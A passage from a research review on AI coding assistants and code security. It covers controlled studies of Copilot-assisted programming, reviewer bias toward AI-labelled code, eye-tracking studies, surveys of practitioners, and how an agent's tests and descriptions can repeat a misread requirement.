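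The C task went differently. The assistant often replied in JavaScript, nobody copied its output directly, and security was similar in the two groups.

The overall effect is less certain than its reputation suggests. Perry and colleagues report significant differences on particular errors in four tasks. When they pooled the tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. One of the single-task results is also doubtful. According to the paper's text, 7% of people without the assistant wrote database code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 36% of those with it. The detailed breakdown gives 21% instead of 7%, and only 21% is consistent with the other percentages for that group. The comparison is then between 3 of 14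 people without the assistant and 12 of 33 with it, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

Participants rated how correct and how secure they thought each answer was. On every task, people with the assistant gave their answers higher average security ratings than people without it. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. People in the AI group who answered securely also trusted the assistant less than those who did not, averaging 1.5 against 4.0 on the file task and 1.0 against 3.5 on the signing task. But only four people with the assistant answered the file task securely, and only one answered the signing task securely, so the trust averages for secure answers are based on very few people.

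On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 7% for those with it. On the signing task, the two groups copied about equally often (15% and 17%). Of the secure answers, 87% differed considerably from anything the assistant had written.

### A shopping list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They had 58 people, nearly all of them computer science students, write functions for a shopping list in C. The program kept the list as a chain of items in memory, each pointing to the next, which is easy to get wrong. Half of the participants received suggestions from code-cushman-001, a faster and weaker OpenAI model, as grey text in their editor. All participants had two weeks, could use the web, and could run a set of basic tests. Three of the researchers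 then read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and recorded each security bug.

Sandoval and colleagues asked whether the assistant made security worse by more than a tolerable margin, which they set at 10%. Medical researchers use the same method, a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. If μ is the average number of severe bugs per line of code, the hypothesis to reject was

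μ(assisted) > 1.1 × μ(control)

The null hypothesis could be rejected for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group's average was lower in both cases, by up to 22%.

The result depends on counting bugs per line of code. The students with the assistant wrote more code than the control group, 281 lines on average compared with 248, and completed more functions. They had slightly more severe bugs per compiling function, 2.21 compared with 2.09. In total, their compiling functions contained 451 severe bugs, compared with 290 in the control group's. The assisted group also delivered more working functions, but an independent reviewer of their work would have had over 50% more severe bugs to find.

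Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the assisted group's bugs came from. The students had written 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs, so the model's code was about as buggy as their own. Some flaws clearly began with the model. In one, the program copies the address of an item's name instead of the name itself, so the list breaks if another part of the program later releases the memory at that address. Of the 24 assisted participants whose final code contained this flaw, 17 had first seen it in a suggestion. Once the flaw was in a participant's file, the model usually suggested it again. It did so 69 times for one participant, who accepted it five times.

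There is no sign that the students' judgement kept severe bugs out of the code they accepted from the assistant. The most telling comparison is with programs written entirely by OpenAI's models, where the researchers accepted whatever compiled without reviewing it. They examined five such solutions from the model that the students used and found 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, compared with 2.21 for the students who could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Five solutions are too few to rank the two, and the students wrote most of their own code.

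### Why the two studies disagree

The language and the tasks explain much of the difference in results. In most of the Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended on one choice, such as which library to use, and participants could find the right one by searching. A bad suggestion could therefore replace a better answer they would otherwise have found. In the C assignment, nearly everyone made the same mistakes, and the most common bug in both groups was a missing null-pointer check, so the suggestions had little good practice to displace. Perry and colleagues' one C task also showed no clear harm, which fits this explanation.

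The two studies also used assistants differently. The students in the C study received a few lines at a time as they wrote, while Perry's participants could ask for a whole function and paste it in. A current coding agent, which writes the whole change, is much closer to the assistant in Perry's study. The participants' backgrounds probably explain less of the difference in results, since both studies relied mainly on students.

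Differences in what counted as a vulnerability matter more. Perry and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, so one bad choice made it insecure. Sandoval and colleagues counted every bug, so a fourth bug in a function changed their average only slightly. Perry and colleagues also looked for any difference, while Sandoval and colleagues looked for one above 10%, a margin they acknowledge is a value judgement. A medical device manufacturer might well reject a 10% increase in severe bugs per line.

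In a later experiment by Asare and colleagues with 25 participants, Copilot improved security only on the more complex of two realistic C problems, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

### Professional developers and security interfaces

Mousavi and colleagues addressed a weakness of the earlier experiments by recruiting 44 professional developers, all freelancers with at least a year of Java experience. They studied security interfaces, the ready-made functions that programs call to encrypt data or check a user's permission. Each developer did two tasks, one with Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without AI. The researchers varied which task came first and which one had Copilot. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the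 unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants a program access without giving it the user's password. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be evaluated for both correctness and security.

Copilot helped developers a great deal in getting their code to work. All the connection programs worked, but developers averaged 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes.

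No implementation was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, no program checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server. Nineteen programs written without Copilot and 18 written with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one. On the Gmail task, every program lacked two standard protections against forged or intercepted sign-in responses. The few differences slightly favoured Copilot. For example, two developers without it sent data over an unencrypted connection, and none with it did.

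A single omission was enough to fail the demanding "fully secure" standard. When everyone in both conditions makes the same omission, the comparison also can't show whether Copilot makes that omission more likely. The experiment does show that programmers with a year or more of professional experience still omitted the checks, even after a warning that security counted.

After each task, the developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They agreed in 31 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and in 31 of the 44 done without it. On the connection task, 14 developers were confident with Copilot and 17 without, while on the Gmail task 17 were confident with Copilot and 14 without. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings, so they did not reproduce the extra confidence that Perry and colleagues had found. The professionals overestimated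 the security of their work with or without Copilot.

Few of the developers asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their prompts, but five of those had copied the wording of the task. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail code, received sensible recommendations about storing passwords and tokens, and left the task without acting on them. The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of the protocol fault and 42% of the missing server checks. On the Gmail task, it did not mention the missing sign-in protections.

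### Preventive and reactive habits

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, looked at why security comes up so late. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about their habits, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through a command-line agent. They grouped the engineers into three cohorts by when their careers began: six before 2022, four in 2022 or 2023, and five since 2024, when AI tools were already common. Each engineer chose a task with no stated security requirements, such as adding profile updates, setting up a new project, or repairing a file upload that mixed up different users' files. One engineer did all three.

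Only two of the 14 noticed a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's profile code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing a number. The other finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the reply raised a risk the engineer had not considered. The rest either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems. The two came from different cohorts, and the one who found the profile flaw was among the less experienced. Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience does not reliably predict secure use of AI, but two successes in 14 sessions are too few to show a difference between cohorts or rule one out.

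The interview study's larger claim is that AI assistants shift when programmers think about security, from writing code to reviewing it. Before, a programmer might have considered who was allowed to edit a profile while writing the function that edits it. Now the programmer describes the function, the agent writes it, and the programmer considers that question during review or not at all. One engineer said that with AI, "security considerations take a backseat in my head". The interviews support this account, but the study had no group working without AI and no record of how these engineers worked before. The developers whom Mousavi and colleagues observed without Copilot also overlooked security, so part of the "reactive" habit may be older than the tools.

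The change should be easiest to see in the first prompt. Bappy and colleagues report in one place that none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in that prompt, and in another that 12 did not. Either way, most left it out, although they had just discussed security in the interview. Mentioning security can make a difference. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents build web applications from 100 specifications, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph cut the number of problems that automated scanners reported by about a third. However, nobody confirmed that the reported problems were real vulnerabilities, and the applications built with the paragraph relied on about twice as many outside software packages, which can have flaws too.

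In safety-critical projects, engineers write requirements before code, so the first prompt can be much better than those in these sessions. A developer who pastes in the requirement that a pump must stop at a given pressure has already thought about prevention. The reactive habit would then mainly affect hazards that the requirements omit, which are also the ones agents handle worst.

### Is it automation bias?

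People often cite Perry and colleagues as evidence of automation bias because participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Automation bias would produce that result, but the participants might also have known too little to judge any code, or have received flaws that nobody could reasonably have spotted.

Lack of knowledge can't explain the whole result, because Perry and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same knowledge. Knowledge still mattered, since people with security experience copied less on some tasks. The professionals' results look more like a pure knowledge problem, because the developers left out the same checks and were equally confident with and without Copilot, whereas automation bias should have made the two conditions differ.

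Whether participants could have spotted the flaws depends on the task. The signing task meets Jovchevski and colleagues' condition that the person had access to evidence against the system's output, because the evidence was in the library's documentation and every participant had a web browser. One participant received code that lacked an import statement, worked out from the error message which library it needed, tested that the code ran, and submitted it with the weakness still there. This fits the weak form of the bias, in which the person doesn't read the evidence. The file task may be another example. People who answered it securely either already knew the danger or found it by searching, and Perry and colleagues suggest that those with the assistant searched less. They do not report how much anyone searched, so this remains a guess. It matters because if participants used the assistant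 instead of searching, they also skipped checking, which is the core of automation bias.

Developers can now often find evidence that generated code is flawed by asking the AI to review it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents that had just written a memory flaw to review their own code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The older models that Blain and Noiseux tested recognised 70 of their own 89 flaws. A developer who doesn't ask is skipping an easy check. But where Copilot missed the sign-in protections even when asked, a developer without the relevant knowledge had little chance of noticing the problem, and calling the result a bias would blame the person for a flaw that neither the person nor the tool could detect.

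High or low confidence is only weak evidence of how much people rely on an aid. Code that runs can make people confident whoever wrote it, and the students in the flight simulator obeyed an aid that they underrated. Sandoval and colleagues asked their participants only about their background, so their study did not measure confidence.

Programmers accepted plausible code from strangers long before AI assistants existed. Perry and colleagues cite a study in which 15.4% of Android apps contained code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities as a result. Some of the apparent deference to AI may be a general willingness to use any code that seems to work. None of these user studies tested this by labeling the same flawed code as AI-written in some cases and human-written in others, though other researchers have done something similar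 with independent reviewers.

For a safety-critical project, which flaws get through matters more than why they do. Running the code exposes some faults, and the developer who prompted the assistant removes many of those. The remaining faults are disproportionately hard to see, so the independent reviewer starts with a harder set. Suppose a change contains 100 faults, half of them easy to see and half hard, and each of two people catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Both would miss about 41 faults, nearly all of them hard. Each person working alone would miss 50 of the 100, so multiplying their overall miss rates would predict only 25. The numbers are invented, but this calculation makes two human checks look safer than they are whenever both people tend to miss the same faults.

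## Whether reviewers judge code differently when told an AI wrote it

Researchers can test whether trust in AI lowers scrutiny by showing reviewers the same code, labeled as written by either a person or an AI, so that it is equally hard to check in both cases. If trust makes reviewers careless, they should accept more incorrect code when it is labeled as AI-written. If they distrust AI, they should accept less incorrect code, and will probably also reject some correct code.

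### Accepting a wrong revision

On sites such as GitHub, people replying to a reviewer's comment can attach replacement code, which others can accept or reject with a single action. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) suspected that people rely on these suggested revisions when the code is hard to follow, and that it might matter who made the suggestion. They asked 385 people to review a set of changes that included a suggested revision. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations. Some revisions were correct and others were not, so the researchers could count both over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) and under-compliance (rejecting a correct one).

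Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. There was also no statistically supported sign that complexity did more harm under one label than the other, and Singh and colleagues treat the differences they saw there as exploratory.

The label could still have a small effect. With about 190 people under each label, the margin of error on a simple difference between two acceptance rates can reach 10 percentage points, and it is wider if only some participants judged an incorrect revision. If reviewers were five points more likely to accept a wrong revision when told an AI wrote it, the difference would add up over thousands of changes, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

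The effect of complexity has at least two plausible explanations. Complex code may have hidden the errors, so that participants could not tell right revisions from wrong ones, or it may have made checking so laborious that they stopped early, which is how Lyell and Coiera explain automation bias in single tasks. In signal detection terms, the first would lower sensitivity, while the second could lower sensitivity and also make people less willing to object. Either way, participants could accept a revision with one click without having worked out whether it was right.

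### Ratings at a company where nearly everyone uses AI

The largest experiment on AI labels is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In it, 447 Microsoft software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The description of each change ended by stating either that AI had helped generate the code or that no AI had been used. The page also gave the author's job title, either the most junior grade of engineer or principal engineer. The researchers shuffled titles, AI statements and code for each participant, so across the group every piece of code appeared with every combination of title and statement.

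The AI statement lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). It made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or to the number of comments reviewers left. Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author had a junior job title, and they rated junior authors 0.178 standard deviations less competent. This makes the lack of a detectable AI effect more convincing, because the same people reviewing the same code did respond to other information about the author.

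Earlier researchers had found a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty was close to zero among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves, but only 41% of the staff had. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. Butler and colleagues conclude that the penalty fades as AI becomes familiar. Schilke and Reimann, who ran thirteen experiments on tasks from data analysis to creative writing, expect it to last, because in their data even people who favoured technology trusted AI users somewhat less.

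Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the sentence about AI, which would have diluted its effect. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether participants had noticed it, but they searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses when the description disclosed AI use and in 7 of 236 when it did not, so at least some had read the sentence.

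The experiment also measured opinions of the code rather than the share of bugs found, and a reviewer could rate two pieces of code alike but check one less carefully. The number of comments, a rough measure of effort, did not differ, but some participants left none even on code with planted bugs. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review. The wording of the label also matters because it described a person who had used AI for help and remained the author. That is closer to reviewing a colleague's AI-assisted code than to reviewing a pull request that an agent opened by itself.

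### Experiments with automated repair tools

Before language models wrote much code, researchers ran similar experiments with automated program repair, in which a tool proposes a fix for a known bug. These experiments are closer to the case of an agent working alone, because the code was labeled as machine-written.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, scanned the brains of 37 computer science students as they reviewed 60 real pull requests from C and C++ projects. Each pull request carried the name and face of a man or a woman, or a label attributing it to a machine, and these labels varied between participants. Participants were less likely to accept changes labelled as a machine's work, and they acknowledged a bias against machines. They also accepted changes more often when the apparent author was a woman,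 but did not acknowledge any gender bias.

Automation bias would predict the opposite of this bias against machines, but the study's design limits what it can show about real reviews. Participants saw each pull request for 25 seconds, too little time for anyone to verify a change to an unfamiliar C program, so the author's identity was one of the few things they could judge by. Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The students were unaware of their gender bias, which is also a reason for caution about any study that relies on reviewers' accounts of their own judgement.

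In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students each reviewed six fixes to JFreeChart, a Java charting library, with up to ten minutes to accept or reject each fix. The researchers randomly attributed three of the fixes to a repair tool and three to an invented programmer. They found no significant difference between the labels in how often students accepted a fix, how often they were right or how long they took. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

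The students seemed to spend more effort on the code when it was labeled as written by a person, and more on the tests when it was labeled as written by a machine. This finding is provisional. Bertram and colleagues report the overall test as significant, but its F-statistic of 2.149 on 1 and 5 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. If the pattern is real, a label could plausibly weaken review without changing how long it takes, since a reviewer who reads the tests instead of the code will miss any fault the tests do not cover.

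The students rated fixes labeled as human more readable and better in style, but they rated those labeled as the machine's higher for overall quality and felt more comfortable giving the machine a critical task. Bertram and colleagues suggest that the participants' youth may partly explain this. They cite research by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept automated repairs. If that holds for coding agents, a senior engineer reviewing brake software is more likely to be suspicious of an AI's work than impressed by it.

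### How long reviewers look, and how closely

Acceptance decisions are a crude measure of scrutiny, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can both approve the same change. Eye tracking gives a more detailed record. It identifies fixations, when the eye stays still and takes in what it is looking at, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. Total fixation time on a piece of code shows how long a reviewer spent studying it. Reviewers generally make short saccades when reading line by line and long ones when skimming.

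Khojah and colleagues used both measures with 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, who had seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. All the code was written by humans and came from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a tool they invented so that experience with a real product would not affect the results, and told participants that their company required such labels on AI-generated code. Across the sessions, each of seven passages appeared both with and without the label.

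Participants looked longer at passages labeled as AI-written. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages and grew with complexity. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) to the usual 15 or so on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) on the most complex passage, which had 25 lines. But saccades, the eye's jumps from one point to another, were almost the same length with and without the label. For most passages, their average length differed by two or three pixels, while a typical saccade was 85 to 110 pixels long. Reviewers therefore did not read the supposedly AI-written code any more finely, although many said in interviews that they had reviewed it more thoroughly.

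Researchers disagree about what shorter saccades mean. Khojah and colleagues treat them as a sign of more thorough reading, while Bertram and colleagues expected them when a reviewer distrusts the author and searches less efficiently. Neither team found a significant change in saccade length, so the disagreement does not affect the result here, but it shows that eye movements are an indirect measure of how carefully someone reviews code.

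The extra time does not necessarily mean the reviewers found more faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file but did not measure whether anyone detected them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs, but a longer look might also be a sign of confusion.

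The label may have added time for a reason unrelated to trust. It named the tool but also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so part of the 60% could come from having a specification to check against. In the interviews, 14 participants said they had used the prompt in their review, and some repeatedly compared it with the code to check that the tool had done what the author asked. A careful reviewer would do the same with a written requirement for human code.

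The reviewers' criteria may matter more than the time they spent. Twelve of the 32 said they applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on whether the logic was correct. Those who trusted it expected sound logic and untidy code, so they looked at readability and conventions instead. One test manager, who trusted AI-written logic more than human logic, spent longer on the labelled files than on the others but concentrated on quality rather than correctness. This is probably the clearest sign of undue trust in these experiments, though it would look like extra care if judged by time alone.

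Another participant, a game developer, said the label affected how they read complicated code. When a person writes something strangely complex, this developer assumes there was probably a reason for it, but finds the same code suspicious when it comes from an AI. Giving authors the benefit of the doubt on complex code could explain some of the over-acceptance that Singh and colleagues found, in which case labeling code as AI-written might reduce it. Their data do not support such an effect, and one participant's remark is not enough to predict how large it would be.

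### When the label is true

The experimenters at Microsoft and in the CodeForgeAI study assigned the labels regardless of who had written the code, so the labels carried no information about the code's quality. That design is right for measuring prejudice, but an accurate label in a real project can be informative because AI models and people tend to make different mistakes.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 students to check and repair code that GitHub Copilot had generated, and told only some of them where it came from. Participants often did not recognise the code as AI-written unless told. Those who knew did better at checking and repairing it. According to Khojah and colleagues, they also searched more and moved their eyes between code and comments more often.

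Tang and colleagues note that the generated code had more comments than human code, stronger syntax and weaker logic. A reviewer who knows this can spend less time on the syntax and more on the logic, which makes faults easier to find. This is more useful than general suspicion, which also leads reviewers to reject sound code. However, the participants had to repair the code themselves, so they had to understand it better than someone who only approves a change. It is uncertain whether independent reviewers would gain as much. The code also came from an older tool, and a current model's faults may be very different from the ones these students learned to expect.

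### What reviewers report about themselves

Reviewers describe a much larger effect of AI authorship than the experimenters measured. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 58.2% had more than seven years of development experience and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. For human-authored pull requests, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust that the code was correct, and 6.7% reported low or very low trust. For AI-authored ones, 15.5% reported high or very high trust, and 40.2% reported low or very low trust. Overall, 64.9% trusted the AI's work less than human work, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI's work more.

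They also described being stricter with AI-authored changes. When part of a change was probably right but they could not verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. In the same situation, 5.5% would approve the AI-authored change and write down the uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for the human-authored one. For AI-authored changes, 55.2% said they usually felt ready to approve once they could reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes.

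The same respondents did not report using more checks for AI code, however. Asked how they verify complicated logic, they chose an average of 3.03 methods for human code and 2.90 for AI code. The share who said they run the code mentally fell from 56.4% to 46.2%, which seems to conflict with the claim that they rely more on their own reasoning. The share who said they run or inspect tests rose from 52.1% to 65.0%. The respondents seem to use a different mix of checks for AI code, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether that mix would catch more faults.

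*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the survey, reports how willing respondents were to accept a change without asking for further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For each of eight kinds of change, the table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the share who rated the AI version lower than the human one on the full five-point scale. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and in concurrent code several operations overlap in time.

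| Kind of change | Would accept, human-written | Would accept, AI-written | Rated AI version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Concurrent code | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |
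| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

The gap is widest for refactoring, where the reviewer mostly has to trust the author that nothing else has changed. Many respondents would trust a person on this, but few would trust an AI. The gap almost disappears for security-sensitive code, because hardly anyone would accept an unexplained change from either a person or an AI. Reviewers of a brake controller or infusion pump would presumably consider most of its code high-risk, so the answers for concurrent and security-sensitive code are probably a better guide to safety-critical review than those for refactoring.

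All these gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. Respondents always answered the question about human work first, which invites a contrast, and the question about AI work asked whether they would want additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore call the differences upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The respondents were also volunteers. The researchers collected about 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, and people with complaints about AI-generated pull requests may have been more likely to answer.

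### Why the survey and the experiments differ

Part of the difference may come from the methods. When an experiment uses identical code, any penalty for the AI label is a bias, because the code deserves the same rating either way. Survey respondents were thinking of AI-authored pull requests they had received, and if those were worse than the human ones, lower trust would be accurate. Of the 158 respondents who explained why they found AI-authored changes harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. A reviewer who had seen these problems could report low trust in AI work in general and still judge a particular piece of code by its contents, which is roughly what the Microsoft engineers did.

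The researchers also asked about different kinds of author. The survey concerned pull requests that an AI had largely produced, and respondents said they gave more weight to the prompt writer's expertise than to the tool's reputation. At Microsoft, a named person was the author of every change, and having someone to hold responsible may remove much of the distrust. Familiarity seems to explain less than the Microsoft study suggests. In the survey, people who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests showed only a slightly smaller gap in trust, and the correlation of −0.13 was at the edge of statistical significance.

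Finally, reviewers may not do what they report. A reviewer asked about AI-written code knows that the responsible answer is to be careful. In the eye-tracking experiment, most participants said that the label had not changed their approach, and one decided early on that "it's all code", but they still tended to look longer at the labelled passages. Others claimed to be more thorough than their eye movements showed. Since some reviewers understated their attention and others overstated it, researchers cannot correct self-reports simply by assuming that reviewers exaggerate.

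### Whether "automation bias" is the right term

None of these researchers found that labelling code as AI-written made reviewers accept more wrong code. This effect was absent or undetectable in the larger experiments, and where a label did change behaviour, it mostly led reviewers to accept less or look longer. Participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues did accept wrong suggestions, and more often when the code was complex. They followed a ready-made suggestion instead of checking it, which resembles automation bias, but there is no good evidence that they cared whether the suggestion came from a machine. Over-acceptance, meaning accepting a wrong change from any author, describes what they did without naming a cause.

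The flight-simulation experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick do not settle the matter either, because no group received the same wrong instructions from a person. The students might have obeyed a human adviser just as readily. As with code copied from Stack Overflow, the tendency to follow wrong advice may not be specific to machines.

Who wrote the code can still matter indirectly, through complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers accept 20% of wrong changes when the code is simple and 40% when it is complex, whoever wrote it. If a quarter of the wrong changes from people are complex and half of those from an agent are, reviewers will accept 25% of the wrong changes from people and 30% of those from the agent. A company that compared the two rates could easily conclude that its reviewers trusted the agent too much, although they had treated both authors alike. The assumption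 that agents write more complicated code has some support. Of the respondents who explained their difficulty with AI-authored changes, 27.2% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or code that was hard to maintain. If complexity is the cause, telling reviewers to be suspicious of the agent would not remove it, while simpler changes would help with both authors.

A label in a single session also cannot reproduce the trust that people build by working with a system. The students in the flight simulator gained experience relying on their aid. Participants in the label experiments reviewed a handful of changes, except for the students in the brain scanner, and those who reviewed "CodeForgeAI" code had never seen the tool. Complacency could be undetectable on the first day and appear after a hundred sound changes from one agent. To test this, an experiment would have to follow reviewers through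 a long run of mostly correct changes from the same source, attributed to a person for one group and to an agent for the other.

The studies also provide little evidence about developers who prompt the AI themselves. Apart from the students who repaired Copilot's code, the participants judged work they had not asked for. A developer who has spent an hour directing an agent has a stake in the result and may trust it for reasons unrelated to a label.

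Reviewers of safety-critical software differ from most of these participants in ways that could weaken both effects. They usually have formal requirements to check the code against, and a missed fault can injure someone, so they have good reason to be suspicious of code from any author. But suspicion helps little when the reviewer cannot see the fault, as with the missing range check, and the clearest harmful effect appeared in the experiment where the code became harder to understand.

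## How AI-written tests, descriptions and review comments steer the reviewer

Reviewers who judge human and AI code by the same standard could still miss more faults in the AI code if those faults look more like correct code. The accompanying tests, description and review comments may also mislead them. An agent that misunderstands a task will often write the tests and description from the same misunderstanding, and an AI reviewer may comment on other parts of the code but miss the fault.

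### Faults in fluent code

Spinellis argues that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail, so a working change is some evidence of understanding. When an agent writes the change and the automated tests pass, nothing comparable checks whether the person approving it has understood it. People often misjudge their own understanding. In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. Spinellis suspects that the same happens with algorithms and program designs, and that junior programmers are most at risk, because people with little skill tend to overrate their ability.

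The rest of the argument is that people make varied mistakes, which a reviewer can often catch by thinking differently, while a language model's faulty code looks plausible and its fluency makes it seem more trustworthy than it is.

The lost safeguard matters more for the developer who prompts the agent than for an independent reviewer, who could always approve a colleague's code without understanding it. Now the developer may not understand the code either.

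Spinellis offers reasoning but no measurements, and one study's measurements support only part of the argument. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) ran automated analysis tools over more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and by three AI models. The AI code was simpler, more repetitive and about seven lines shorter on average. It also had more high-risk vulnerabilities, such as passwords written into the code. This fits Spinellis's picture of serious faults in easily readable code. But the AI code also contained more unused elements and leftover debugging values, the kind of clue Spinellis expects in human code.

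The tools in that study detect faults by their form, so they can miss a wrong speed limit, which has the same form as a right one. The samples were also short pieces of code from 2025 models, and a whole change by an agent may be more complex. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that code grew more in size and complexity when projects adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people.

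Faulty repairs that pass their tests are better evidence that AI faults can be plausible. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 repairs by 39 agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports. A stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 of them (18.6%). Some of the stronger tests require behaviour that was not in the bug report, so the true share of faulty repairs is probably lower.

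Some evidence also suggests that human errors are more varied. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the errors of AI-written test programs clustered tightly while human errors were widely spread. When errors cluster, a reviewer who cannot see a certain type of fault will miss it every time the agent repeats it, but a reviewer who has learned the pattern can look for it, as the students who knew they were checking Copilot's code seem to have done.

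None of these researchers tested Spinellis's argument directly, which would mean giving reviewers unlabelled human and AI code with comparable faults and counting the faults they found. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human code, but this could be due to harder code, worse code or lower trust.

### One misreading in the code, the tests and the description

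Suppose a shuttle bus must brake automatically when its speed reaches 30 km/h. The speed sensor reports metres per second, which is documented only in its manual. An agent assumes the unit is km/h and writes code that applies the brakes when the reading is above 30. It then writes one test checking that a reading of 29 leaves the brakes off and another checking that a reading of 31 applies them. Both pass. In its description of the change, the agent writes that the shuttle now brakes above 30 km/h and that the tests cover both sides of the limit.

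The code has two faults. Thirty metres per second is 108 km/h, which the shuttle cannot reach, so the brakes will never come on. The comparison also leaves out 30 itself, although the requirement includes it. The tests and the description match the code, so comparing them will not reveal either fault. A reviewer could find the boundary fault by noticing the word "reaches" in the requirement, but would have to open the sensor's manual to find the unit fault.

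In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe an agent that writes both a program and its tests from its own interpretation of the specification, and keeps working until the program passes. A pass is evidence that the program matches the agent's interpretation, but it is evidence about the specification only if that interpretation was right. Sion and April compare this to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail in related ways. Code and tests from one agent are much less independent than those versions were.

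An agent that misreads a requirement can repeat the misreading in its tests, so a reviewer may expect too much of a passing test suite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of an agent's changes are faulty. In 30 of these, the code does not do what the agent intended, and in the other 20 the agent misread the requirement. If its tests catch 90% of the first kind and none of the second, 23 faulty changes reach the reviewer. A reviewer who believes the tests catch 90% of all faults expects only five. Misreadings have also risen from 40% of the faulty changes to 87%, so the reviewer most needs to check the code against the requirement, and comparing it with the agent's tests will help very little.

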